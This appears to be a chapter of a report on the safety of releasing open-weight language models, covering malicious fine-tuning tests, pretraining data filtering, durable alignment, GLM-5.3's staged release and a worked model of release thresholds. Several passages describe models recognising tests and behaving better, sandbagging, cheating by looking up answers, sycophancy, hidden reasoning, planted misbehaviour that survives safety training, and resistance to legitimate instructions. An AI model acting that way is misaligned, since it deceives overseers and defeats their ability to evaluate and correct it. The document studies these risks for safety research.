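Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are of little use for judging an open-weight model, because anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore attacked OpenAI's own model before its release. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

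OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to use a web browser and practised on specialist material, including laboratory instructions containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. The hacking version practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

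OpenAI compared the results with those of its hosted model o3 and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires extra safeguards. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on hands-on laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the rest. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran four more tests and found it about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of R1-0528. On professional-level hacking challenges, it scored three points below o3, and it failed all five simulated network attacks when it had no hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the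 professional set. That many attempts might be practical in private but would be hard to hide on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. It decided that the release would not, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well, and it went ahead with the release.

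Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over those models. That makes the case for release somewhat stronger. On the other hand, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during OpenAI's assessment. gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger step if OpenAI had compared it only with R1-0528, the model it first used for comparison.

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement (METR, 2025). It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had never published what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either came to the High threshold. Whether OpenAI should release the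 weights was outside the scope of METR's review.

### What a ceiling on misuse leaves open

Malicious fine-tuning estimates the most that a capable attacker could get out of a model, but the estimate can be too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back material that OpenAI had filtered out. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such testing a crucial step before an open-weight release, and it is hard to think of a better test for misuse.

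A low limit on a model's capabilities also gives some protection against misalignment. If a model can't break into a network after weeks of training on hacking, it is unlikely to do so on its own in pursuit of an unintended aim. This is a good argument about catastrophes that require great skill.

But it doesn't help with most of the misbehaviour in the earlier cases, which required little capability. GPT-4o needed no special ability to flatter people, and the model behind MJ Rathbun needed only to search the web and write a blog post. Kimi K3 got its answers by downloading a public file. To predict faults like these, a developer has to find out what the unaltered model tends to do, and training it to be dangerous doesn't reveal that.

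When OpenAI tested gpt-oss's hacking skills, its researchers gave the model a web browser, blocked the sites they knew contained solutions, and saw no cheating. The scores were therefore a trustworthy measure of skill, but the tests left open whether gpt-oss would look up the answers if it could, as K3 did a year later.

OpenAI did test the unaltered model in other ways. The larger gpt-oss was worse than o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model, at following its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test it passed 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. It also gave false answers to 49% of questions about people, compared with 36% for o4-mini. These results are useful warnings for deployers, but the model card lists no tests for sycophancy, scheming (covertly pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend) or sabotage. Three months earlier, OpenAI had promised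 to treat deception as a reason to block updates to ChatGPT.

One of OpenAI's training decisions may help deployers catch misalignment themselves. Models like gpt-oss write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning, so that anyone running the model could monitor that reasoning. Deployers still have to build the monitor, and later fine-tuning could undo this benefit.

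### What Thinking Machines tested and what it published

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small two weeks later. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports internal tests of dangerous knowledge, willingness to help with misuse, and responses to harmful text, images and audio. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and found that the fine-tuned models gave no new help with weapons or hacking.

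Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

As described, this testing covers misalignment much better than the gpt-oss tests did. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) adds that the company checked for sycophancy and validation of delusions, using long conversations designed to bring out problems that don't show up in short ones. OpenAI had missed both faults in GPT-4o.

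But Thinking Machines published very few results. The card gives safety scores from two public benchmarks, both about misuse. Inkling scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists jailbreaks. On FORTRESS, it scored 78.0% for handling adversarial requests safely and 95.9% for answering similar but harmless ones. The smaller model scored 71.6% on the adversarial part, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026). Neither card gives a score for sycophancy, deception or sabotage.

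| Test | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skills after malicious fine-tuning | Detailed results | Conclusion only |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Scores by category | Scores on two benchmarks |
| Sycophancy | No test listed | Tested, no figures |
| Scheming and sabotage | No test listed | Tested, brief conclusion |
| Outside review | Three reviewers of the fine-tuning method, one of which published its own account | Four testers, whose findings the company summarises together |

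According to the card's only sentence on loss of control, Thinking Machines evaluated agentic capability, strategic deception and sabotage potential, and found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities". That describes how well Inkling could deceive or sabotage, but not how often it tried. A deployer running thousands of agents would want to know how often, because a model that is bad at deception can still attempt it regularly.

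Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its assessments of more than a dozen models, with a sentence or two on each, but as of August 2026 had no entry for Inkling. Thinking Machines may have good results that it has not published. It describes its post as a high-level framework and promises a fuller one that will include the conditions under which it would stop a release. Until then, a company choosing between Inkling and another model can't use Apollo's work to compare them.

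### When a model recognises the test

Even full results from Apollo would need careful reading, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of real situations but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − *r*) × *m*.

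With *m* at 10% and *r* at 90%, the measured rate is 1%, a tenth of the real one. A developer that knew *r* could correct for this, but a model doesn't always mention its suspicions, so the developer has to guess *r*. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero whatever the real rate is, and no correction can recover it.

Apollo Research has found this awareness in several leading models. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong awareness of being tested and also sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had assessed before. When Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to scheme, covert misbehaviour fell considerably, but the models also got better at recognising tests, so it was hard to tell how much of the improvement was real.

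Later work by Apollo suggests that training may add to the problem. It found that the reinforcement learning that companies use on their products makes models more inclined to seek reward. If so, a falling rate of visible misbehaviour could mean that models are better aligned, or only that they are better at doing what they think the grader wants.

Malicious fine-tuning is less vulnerable to this because it rewards the model for completing the dangerous task. A model that held back would lose reward, so the training would push it to try harder. The same method can't be used to measure honesty, because a model trained to score well on honesty tests may have learned only to recognise them.

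A developer can get better evidence by watching the model in real use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy this way. An open-weight developer can do the same if it offers the model through an API before releasing the weights.

### Knowledge that a model never learned

Developers can't correct a published model, so they want safeguards that survive whatever users do to the weights. Safeguards added late in training do badly at this. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it can take just minutes and a few dozen examples to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering.

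Removing dangerous material before training works much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models it first filtered out material related to biological weapons. The filters searched every document for a list of specialist terms. About 92% of documents in the main training set contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept immediately. The strictest filter discarded the rest, while a gentler one sent some of them to a small classifier that decided which to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

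The filtered models contained little knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. When the researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into them, the filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt or they found it with a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such information. The models were also small and not meant to compete with the best of their size.

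OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several other biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction. Halving a dataset may leave enough for a capable model to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, and that model cards rarely give enough detail to tell.

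### Why filtering doesn't make a model honest

Filtering works on knowledge that comes from particular documents. A model that has never read about the right conditions for growing a certain virus is unlikely to work them out, so an attacker would have to supply them.

Honesty is a tendency, not a piece of knowledge that can be left out of the training data. Ordinary novels, court reports and emails are full of people lying and flattering each other, and a model that had read none of them would be useless for detecting fraud. Almost any capable model therefore knows how to deceive. Whether it does so depends on which behaviours training has encouraged, and a fine-tune can change that without teaching it anything new. Casper and colleagues find that the evidence so far is consistent with this, since removing a whole scientific field from the training data builds a lasting safeguard, but filtering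 aimed at simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, does not.

Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals, even when nobody means it to. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests, and it complied with none of those in a standard test. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, and it complied with 67% of the harmful requests. Using 5,000 examples raised the figure only to 68%.

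### Making good behaviour last

Several teams tried in 2026 to make aligned behaviour more durable. The most ambitious attempt came from OpenAI, where Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with training on realistic conversations, which rewarded 15 traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training.

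The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that it had not trained on, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In another experiment, the added conversations were all about health, but the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks. This is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment, because good behaviour in one area spread to others.

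The researchers then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, a kind of training that can cause emergent misalignment. The model became less aligned, but by less than the comparison model did. Open-weight developers would most like to see this kind of resistance, but it was only partial, and the researchers say they don't yet know what produced it. They also measured success with behavioural tests, which a model may recognise as tests.

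Another approach starts earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models pretrained on extra text about well-behaved AI. Their better behaviour persisted through the rest of their training and then through further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. This was the ordinary kind of fine-tuning that most deployers do, not a deliberate attempt to corrupt the models.

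*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that alignment added at the end of training is shallow: it mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and further training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned at the start. If so, developers should train in good behaviour from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* only partly supports this account, because its models showed no sign of being pulled back. *Beyond Safe Data* concludes that deep alignment is still an open problem.

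Durability can also be a drawback, because bad behaviour may last too. *Beyond Safe Data* cites an experiment in which hidden misbehaviour that researchers had planted in models survived several kinds of safety training. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some of a model's decisions resist even legitimate instructions from whoever is running it, and that fine-tuning sometimes makes the resistance worse. A developer that made a model's dispositions very hard to change would need to be sure they were the right ones, because deployers would have trouble correcting a mistake.

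For now, anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has to test it again, because the original developer tested different weights. Thinking Machines advises developers not to use Inkling in medicine or law without additional fine-tuning, their own validation, and human oversight.

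## GLM-5.3: should irreversibility lower the trigger threshold?

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.AI found that its new model, GLM-5.3, was better at hacking than planned, and held back the weights for about two weeks to run more tests. Z.AI was worried about misuse, and a developer can partly measure that risk by training a model to be dangerous. Misalignment is harder to measure before release, so a developer has to decide what chance of a hidden flaw it will accept. A simple calculation suggests that this chance should be about a fifth as large for an open release as for a hosted one, because the flaw would do harm for much longer.

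### Testers first, then customers, then everyone

On 14 August, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it made by training GLM-5.2 further. Z.AI admits in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during that training. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack test that the British and American agencies had given Kimi K3, Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for K3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was still well ahead at 76.5%.

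DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the model's unexpected gains to its training rewards. Z.AI deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend to make it so much better at exploiting them.

The company then opened access in steps. Selected security partners first tried the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company next widened access through the API, and it released the weights last. *GLM-5.3* by the Italian company noze dates the weights to 25 August, while Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates them to 28 August, so the delay lasted 11 or 14 days. Z.AI acknowledged that once the weights were released, it could not control how people modified or used the model.

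Copies spread quickly. By 2 September, people had downloaded the full model 94,403 times, and other developers had published several compressed versions, one of which had 74,544 downloads. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had 441,348 downloads. Its weights were released before the full model's. Although Flash had first appeared on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, DeepLearning.AI's article mentions no safety delay for it.

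Z.AI deserves credit for waiting, but it hadn't made an if-then commitment. It decided to delay the release after seeing the model, and the model card doesn't give the results of the two weeks of testing or identify any result that would have stopped the release.

The card also has no information on how often GLM-5.3 misbehaves, although Z.AI clearly expected some misbehaviour. In its hacking tests, Z.AI deleted the project history and blocked most websites "to prevent the agent from cheating". In a coding test, Z.AI used a second model to catch forbidden commands. It could have used the same safeguards to count how often GLM-5.3 tried to cheat, which a company about to run the model as an agent would want to know.

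### Stricter limits for open weights

In November 2026, Z.AI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, published their framework for managing the risks of open-weight models. In it, Tse and colleagues argue that a developer who plans to publish a model's weights should treat the model as dangerous at a lower level of capability.

They give three reasons. The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it and restrict them, while a downloaded copy may run anywhere. Publishing the weights also gives everyone access to the model at once, including skilled teams that can strip out the safeguards and share the modified model with people who couldn't have removed them. A developer can judge a hosted model with its filters on, as customers will use it, but has to judge an open one by the most that a well-funded team could get out of it.

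A fourth consideration can weigh against lowering the threshold. Open weights also help defenders, and a society that withstands attacks well can tolerate a more capable model. For example, Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models after safeguards had stopped leading American models from helping.

Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh all four together and then put the model in one of three zones:

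- In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers or offering the model only through an API while it considers the weights.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and evaluate the model again.

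Openness matters most in the yellow zone, because the filters and monitoring that would let a developer go ahead with a hosted model can't be enforced once the weights are published. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only pass the problem on to hosting sites and deployers under the framework.

The framework gives no numbers for any of this, and it allows for different developers reaching different conclusions about the same model. That makes it hard for an outsider to check whether Z.AI has followed it.

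### The risk the framework leaves out

Loss of control is the extreme case of misalignment, in which people can no longer direct, contain or shut down an AI system. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks that openness makes worse because they see no substantial evidence that openness worsens it. They promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This is a fair reading of the record so far. Kimi K3 read some public files, R1 wrote insecure code for certain customers, and neither is known to have caused a disaster that a rollback would have prevented. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly puts the probability of loss of control at about the same for every kind of deployment, including internal use.

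But both frameworks could be right about probability and still underestimate the danger. A flaw that is equally likely in a hosted and an open model will do more harm in the open one if people run it for longer. Tse and colleagues recognise this but list it under accidents.

The case for a stricter misalignment threshold depends on whether flaws last longer in open models, not on whether openness makes models misaligned. There is some evidence that they do last longer. For example, companies kept selling access to WizardLM-2 for 31 months after Microsoft withdrew it.

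### What Meta, OpenAI and Google promise

Meta applies the same standards to open, API and closed releases but tests them differently. Before publishing weights, it assumes an attacker can train the model further, and it trains the model in dangerous skills to see how capable it can become. Meta also promises a public report on each frontier release. These reports are supposed to cover bad behavior encouraged by training, such as scheming and gaming the reward, and Meta will update them when a closed model becomes open. The update commitment should have applied to Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta promised in August to publish within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

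This is a good promise about disclosure, but a developer could report that a model is deceptive and still release it. Meta requires extra safeguards only when a model could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. For loss of control, it looks for two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. The second is an odd test for open weights, because Meta can't monitor other people's copies once it publishes the weights, however well the model behaves.

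OpenAI's commitments also concentrate on very large harms. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk of such harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as areas for research, without the thresholds that apply to biology and hacking.

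OpenAI has since become stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August. By November it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, plus a safety review before releasing a research model to employees and another before releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards.

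OpenAI chose to wait before launching Astra, even though it could have rolled the launch back. It can't roll back published weights, so it would be strange to ask for less evidence before publishing them. But none of the three stages OpenAI describes is specific to public weights.

Google gave up its contractual right to restrict Gemma when it released Gemma 4, so it now has more reason to settle questions about a model before publishing it.

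### A worked example

Suppose releasing a model brings a total benefit of 100 units. The model may have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive its users. If it does, the flaw causes 50 units of harm a month, and someone discovers it after two months.

If the model is hosted, the developer needs another half a month to fix the flaw for everyone. The flaw then does harm for two and a half months, for a total harm of 125. If *p* is the probability that the model has the flaw, release is worthwhile if 125 × *p* is less than 100, which means *p* must be below 0.80.

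If the weights are public, 40% of use stops or moves to a corrected version as soon as the flaw becomes known, and 60% stays on the flawed version for 18 more months. The harm is 100 before discovery and 540 afterwards, for a total of 640. Release is now worthwhile only if *p* is below 0.16.

A developer can also host the model first and publish the weights later. Suppose the developer finds and fixes 60% of flaws during the hosted stage. The expected harm from a flaw is then about 331, and the limit rises to 0.30.

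| How the developer releases the model | Harm if there is a flaw | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 50 × 2.5 = 125 | 0.80 |
| Open at once | (50 × 2) + (0.6 × 50 × 18) = 640 | 0.16 |
| Hosted, then open | (0.6 × 125) + (0.4 × 640) = 331 | 0.30 |

The last row excludes the cost of the delay and any extra harm that an undiscovered flaw does during the hosted stage.

A developer that puts the chance of a flaw at 25% should therefore launch the hosted model first and publish the weights only if no flaw turns up while it is hosted. With a lower trigger threshold for publishing weights, the same worrying test result can justify delaying the weights without stopping the hosted launch.

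All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure *p* precisely for a real model. The ratio between the first two limits is more reliable than the limits themselves, because it depends on how long the flaw lasts and how much use continues, not on the benefit or the monthly harm. If deployers restrict their agents enough to halve the monthly harm, both limits double, so their ratio stays the same (a limit above 1 means that release is always worthwhile).

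Open release may also bring larger benefits than hosting does. People can run an open model on private data, adapt it to a language that big companies ignore, or study how it works. If those advantages doubled the benefit to 200, the limit for an open release would be 0.31. The limit would return to 0.80 only if the open release were worth 512, about five times as much as the hosted one. Some models may be worth that to researchers and poorer countries, but a developer that relies on this argument should have to make it for that particular model.

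### How long the hosted stage has to last

The assumption that a hosted stage catches 60% of flaws is generous. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to come to light on any day, after two months on average. The share of flaws discovered within *t* months is then

1 − e^(−*t*/2),

where e is about 2.718. Catching 60% would take about 1.8 months. A two-week stage like GLM-5.3's would catch about 21%, and the limit would be only 0.19, barely higher than for publishing at once.

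Some flaws show up much faster. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of them, and a model with a few thousand API customers will attract fewer complaints. Outside testers also need time. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 to 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. The assessment covered hacking, biology and resistance to attack, but not whether the model deceived or cheated its users.

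A hosted stage is also useful only if the developer reads complaints, searches its logs for signs of deception, and holds back the weights if it finds any. Moonshot fixed the publication date for K3's weights at launch, and a developer that does this would have to miss its own deadline to hold them back.

### When a similar model is already available

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates, given what people can already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI used marginal risk to justify releasing gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues also recommend considering it. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for models that surpass the best closed models, and lighter checks for models well below that level.

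The argument works well for misuse. A criminal who already has K3 gains little from a second, equally capable model, while honest users may still benefit from having a choice.

A rival's model affects the calculation differently for misalignment. Suppose three-quarters of a model's users would otherwise run a rival's open model that is just as useful and just as likely to have an equally bad flaw. On average, the release makes no difference to them. For the remaining quarter, it brings a benefit of 25 and possible harm of 160. Dividing 25 by 160 still gives 0.16, because the rival's model reduces the benefit and harm of the release by the same proportion.

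The limit changes if the two models are not equally safe. If the rival's model has no flaw, the release leads three-quarters of the users to leave a sound model. The benefit is still 25, but the possible harm returns to 640, and the limit falls to 0.04. If the rival's model has a known and serious flaw, people may be better off switching, and the limit rises. So a developer that appeals to marginal risk needs to know how the alternatives behave as well as how capable they are, but developers publish very little about their models' behavior.

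Light checks for less capable models also make less sense here, because flattery and deception take little skill. Tse and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can create a lot of risk even if each one adds only a little.

### Whether outsiders would find the flaw sooner

Finding a flaw faster reduces the harm only modestly, because most of the harm comes from people who keep running the flawed version after the flaw is found. Defenders of open weights argue that thousands of outsiders will find a flaw faster than one company can, and they may be right. If outsiders find it in half a month instead of two months, the harm falls from 640 to 565 and the limit rises to 0.18. Even if they find it on the first day, the limit is below 0.19.

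The objection is much stronger for flaws that nobody would find in a hosted model. In the example, a hosted model's flaw would do as much harm as the open model's if it stayed hidden for a little over a year. A subtle tendency to deceive that shows up only when researchers inspect the weights could easily stay hidden that long.

A developer can get some of this scrutiny without publishing anything, by giving selected researchers the weights or letting them run experiments on its own servers. Fewer people would examine the model than after a public release, and the developer might leave out its harshest critics. But the researchers could find a flaw while the developer could still fix every copy.

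Getting people to switch from the flawed version would help more than finding the flaw sooner. If only 30% of use stayed on it, the harm would be 370 and the limit 0.27. DeepSeek's deployers had little reason to switch for safety, since nobody had shown that the later models were free of R1's faults.

### False alarms

Evidence of misalignment is often ambiguous. A model that looks up an answer may have misunderstood the rules, and one that seems to deceive a tester may be playing along with an obviously artificial scenario. With a low threshold, a developer will hold back some sound models.

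Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a test flags 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 8 flawed and 18 sound ones, so a flagged model has about a 31% chance of being flawed.

A developer hosting the model should release it anyway, because 31% is well below 80%, but one planning to publish the weights immediately should hold them back. Publishing a flagged model brings an average benefit of 100 and an average harm of about 197, even though the model will usually turn out to have been fine.

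After stopping, the developer can run a second, equally good test before deciding whether to cancel the release. A model that passes has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the developer can publish it. A model that fails again has a 64% chance of being flawed, a much better reason to hold it back. This assumes the two tests' errors are independent. A model that recognises both as tests may pass both, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the second.

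False alarms are dangerous mainly because people stop listening to warnings. If a company's testers hold up every fourth release and are usually wrong, its managers will find reasons to ignore them, as OpenAI's managers did with the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off. Developers would do better to agree in advance on what a second test will be and how long it may take.

### Rivals who publish anyway

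A developer that waits may see a competitor publish first. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing even a hosted model with "critical risk" if another laboratory had already released a similar one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes a related argument about countries. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he opposes restricting foreign open models and wants to remove the hurdles facing American ones.

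This is a serious objection for misuse, because once a public model has the dangerous ability, holding back a second model with the same ability protects hardly anyone. But a rival's release doesn't fix flaws in a company's own model. If that model tends to deceive people, publishing it adds a new problem, whatever competitors have done.

Waiting still has a downside, because users may settle on the rival's model and never come back. In the example, if the chance of a flaw is 10%, a hosted stage reduces the expected harm by about 31, so it is worthwhile unless the delay destroys more than 31% of the benefit. If the chance is only 2%, the stage reduces the expected harm by about 6, and even a modest delay may outweigh that.

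The developer also keeps earning money during a hosted stage. Z.AI sold GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and its API while people waited for the weights. Customers who can't send their data to Z.AI lose out, and they often have the best reasons to want open weights.

The example leaves out a problem created by competition. Delay puts the developer at a disadvantage, but most of the harm from a flaw falls on deployers and the public, so a company that considers only its own interests will set its limit too high. This is a reason for several developers to make the same promise, or for a government to require it.

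### Extraordinary evidence

In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and said that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

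In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, describes this exchange and sides with the defenders of open weights. He accepts that release is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restricting it. But he would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm (mass casualties or something comparable) much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that description.

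Buytaert is right to expect strong evidence from governments before they ban a model. A government that can ban a model on weak evidence can also ban one because it is foreign, or to protect an established company from competition. A ban affects everyone in the country, while a developer that holds back its own model leaves people free to use another.

But his test isn't much help to a developer deciding what to do about its own model. It excludes ordinary product failures, and nearly all the misalignment seen so far has been of that kind. OpenAI was right to conclude that it shouldn't have launched the version of GPT-4o that flattered people, even though the flattery wouldn't have justified a government ban.

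Buytaert also argues that responsibility should follow control. Product builders control what an agent may do, so they should answer for its permissions. Model developers should answer for testing and the decision to release. This principle supports a stricter threshold for developers, because if release is the last decision they make about every copy, they should take the most care over it.

Amodei's position fits the example reasonably well, because a compulsory test provides evidence without deciding in advance which models to block. But the version Buytaert reports applies to both open and closed models, and a single pass mark would be either too strict for hosted models or too lenient for open ones. Anthropic sells closed models, so it could also benefit from a higher pass mark for its open competitors.

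### What a developer could promise

A developer could start by making misalignment tests a condition of release. Before any deliberate attempt to make the model dangerous, it would test the version it intends to publish for deception, sabotage, cheating and flattery over long conversations. It would then fine-tune the model on ordinary material such as customer-service transcripts and repeat the tests, since most deployers will do similar fine-tuning.

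The company would have to publish the pass marks in advance, with a stricter one for releasing the weights than for offering the model through the API. It could promise to hold back the weights if the model breaks an explicit rule in more than a stated share of attempts, or if testers can't tell whether it recognises the test. This would be more useful than a promise never to release a model that cheats, which would block every release, since every model that AISI tested tried to cheat. Someone outside the company should run at least part of the testing and be free to publish the result.

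The second promise would be to host the model for a minimum period before releasing the weights. Under the example's assumptions, about two months would be right, and the period should restart if the developer changes the model substantially. The period could be shorter for a small model that adds little to those already available, as long as it has passed the tests. Any release date for the weights should be conditional, so that the developer can miss it without breaking a promise.

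Third, the developer could name a person or team that anyone can report misbehaviour to, and promise to reply within a few days. Scott Shambaugh didn't know which company to contact about the agent that attacked him. Software projects routinely have such contacts. Drupal's security team takes reports privately, prepares a fix, and publishes it together with the advisory. On its own, a contact would barely change the figures in the example, because it mainly speeds up discovery. It becomes more valuable if deployers can also leave an address and get a warning when somebody else finds a flaw.

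The last promise would be to publish an advisory and train a successor. The advisory should include a test for deployers to run. The successor should come with test results from outside evaluators, and it should have the same licence and about the same size as the old model, so a small company can adopt it without buying new hardware.

This promise changes the example's results more than any other made after release. If it halved the share of use that stays on the flawed version, to 30%, and the developer had hosted the model long enough to catch 60% of flaws, the expected harm would fall to 223 and the limit would rise to 0.45. The developer would still need better evidence than for a purely hosted model, but it could justifiably publish many more of its models.

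Reaching the largest hosts would cover much of that. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 already requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before using it commercially. Z.AI could add a condition that they tell their customers about an advisory and offer the successor within a month. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people downloaded almost five times as often in the first days, has no such clause. For most users, the promise would therefore depend on Z.AI making a successor they wanted to install.
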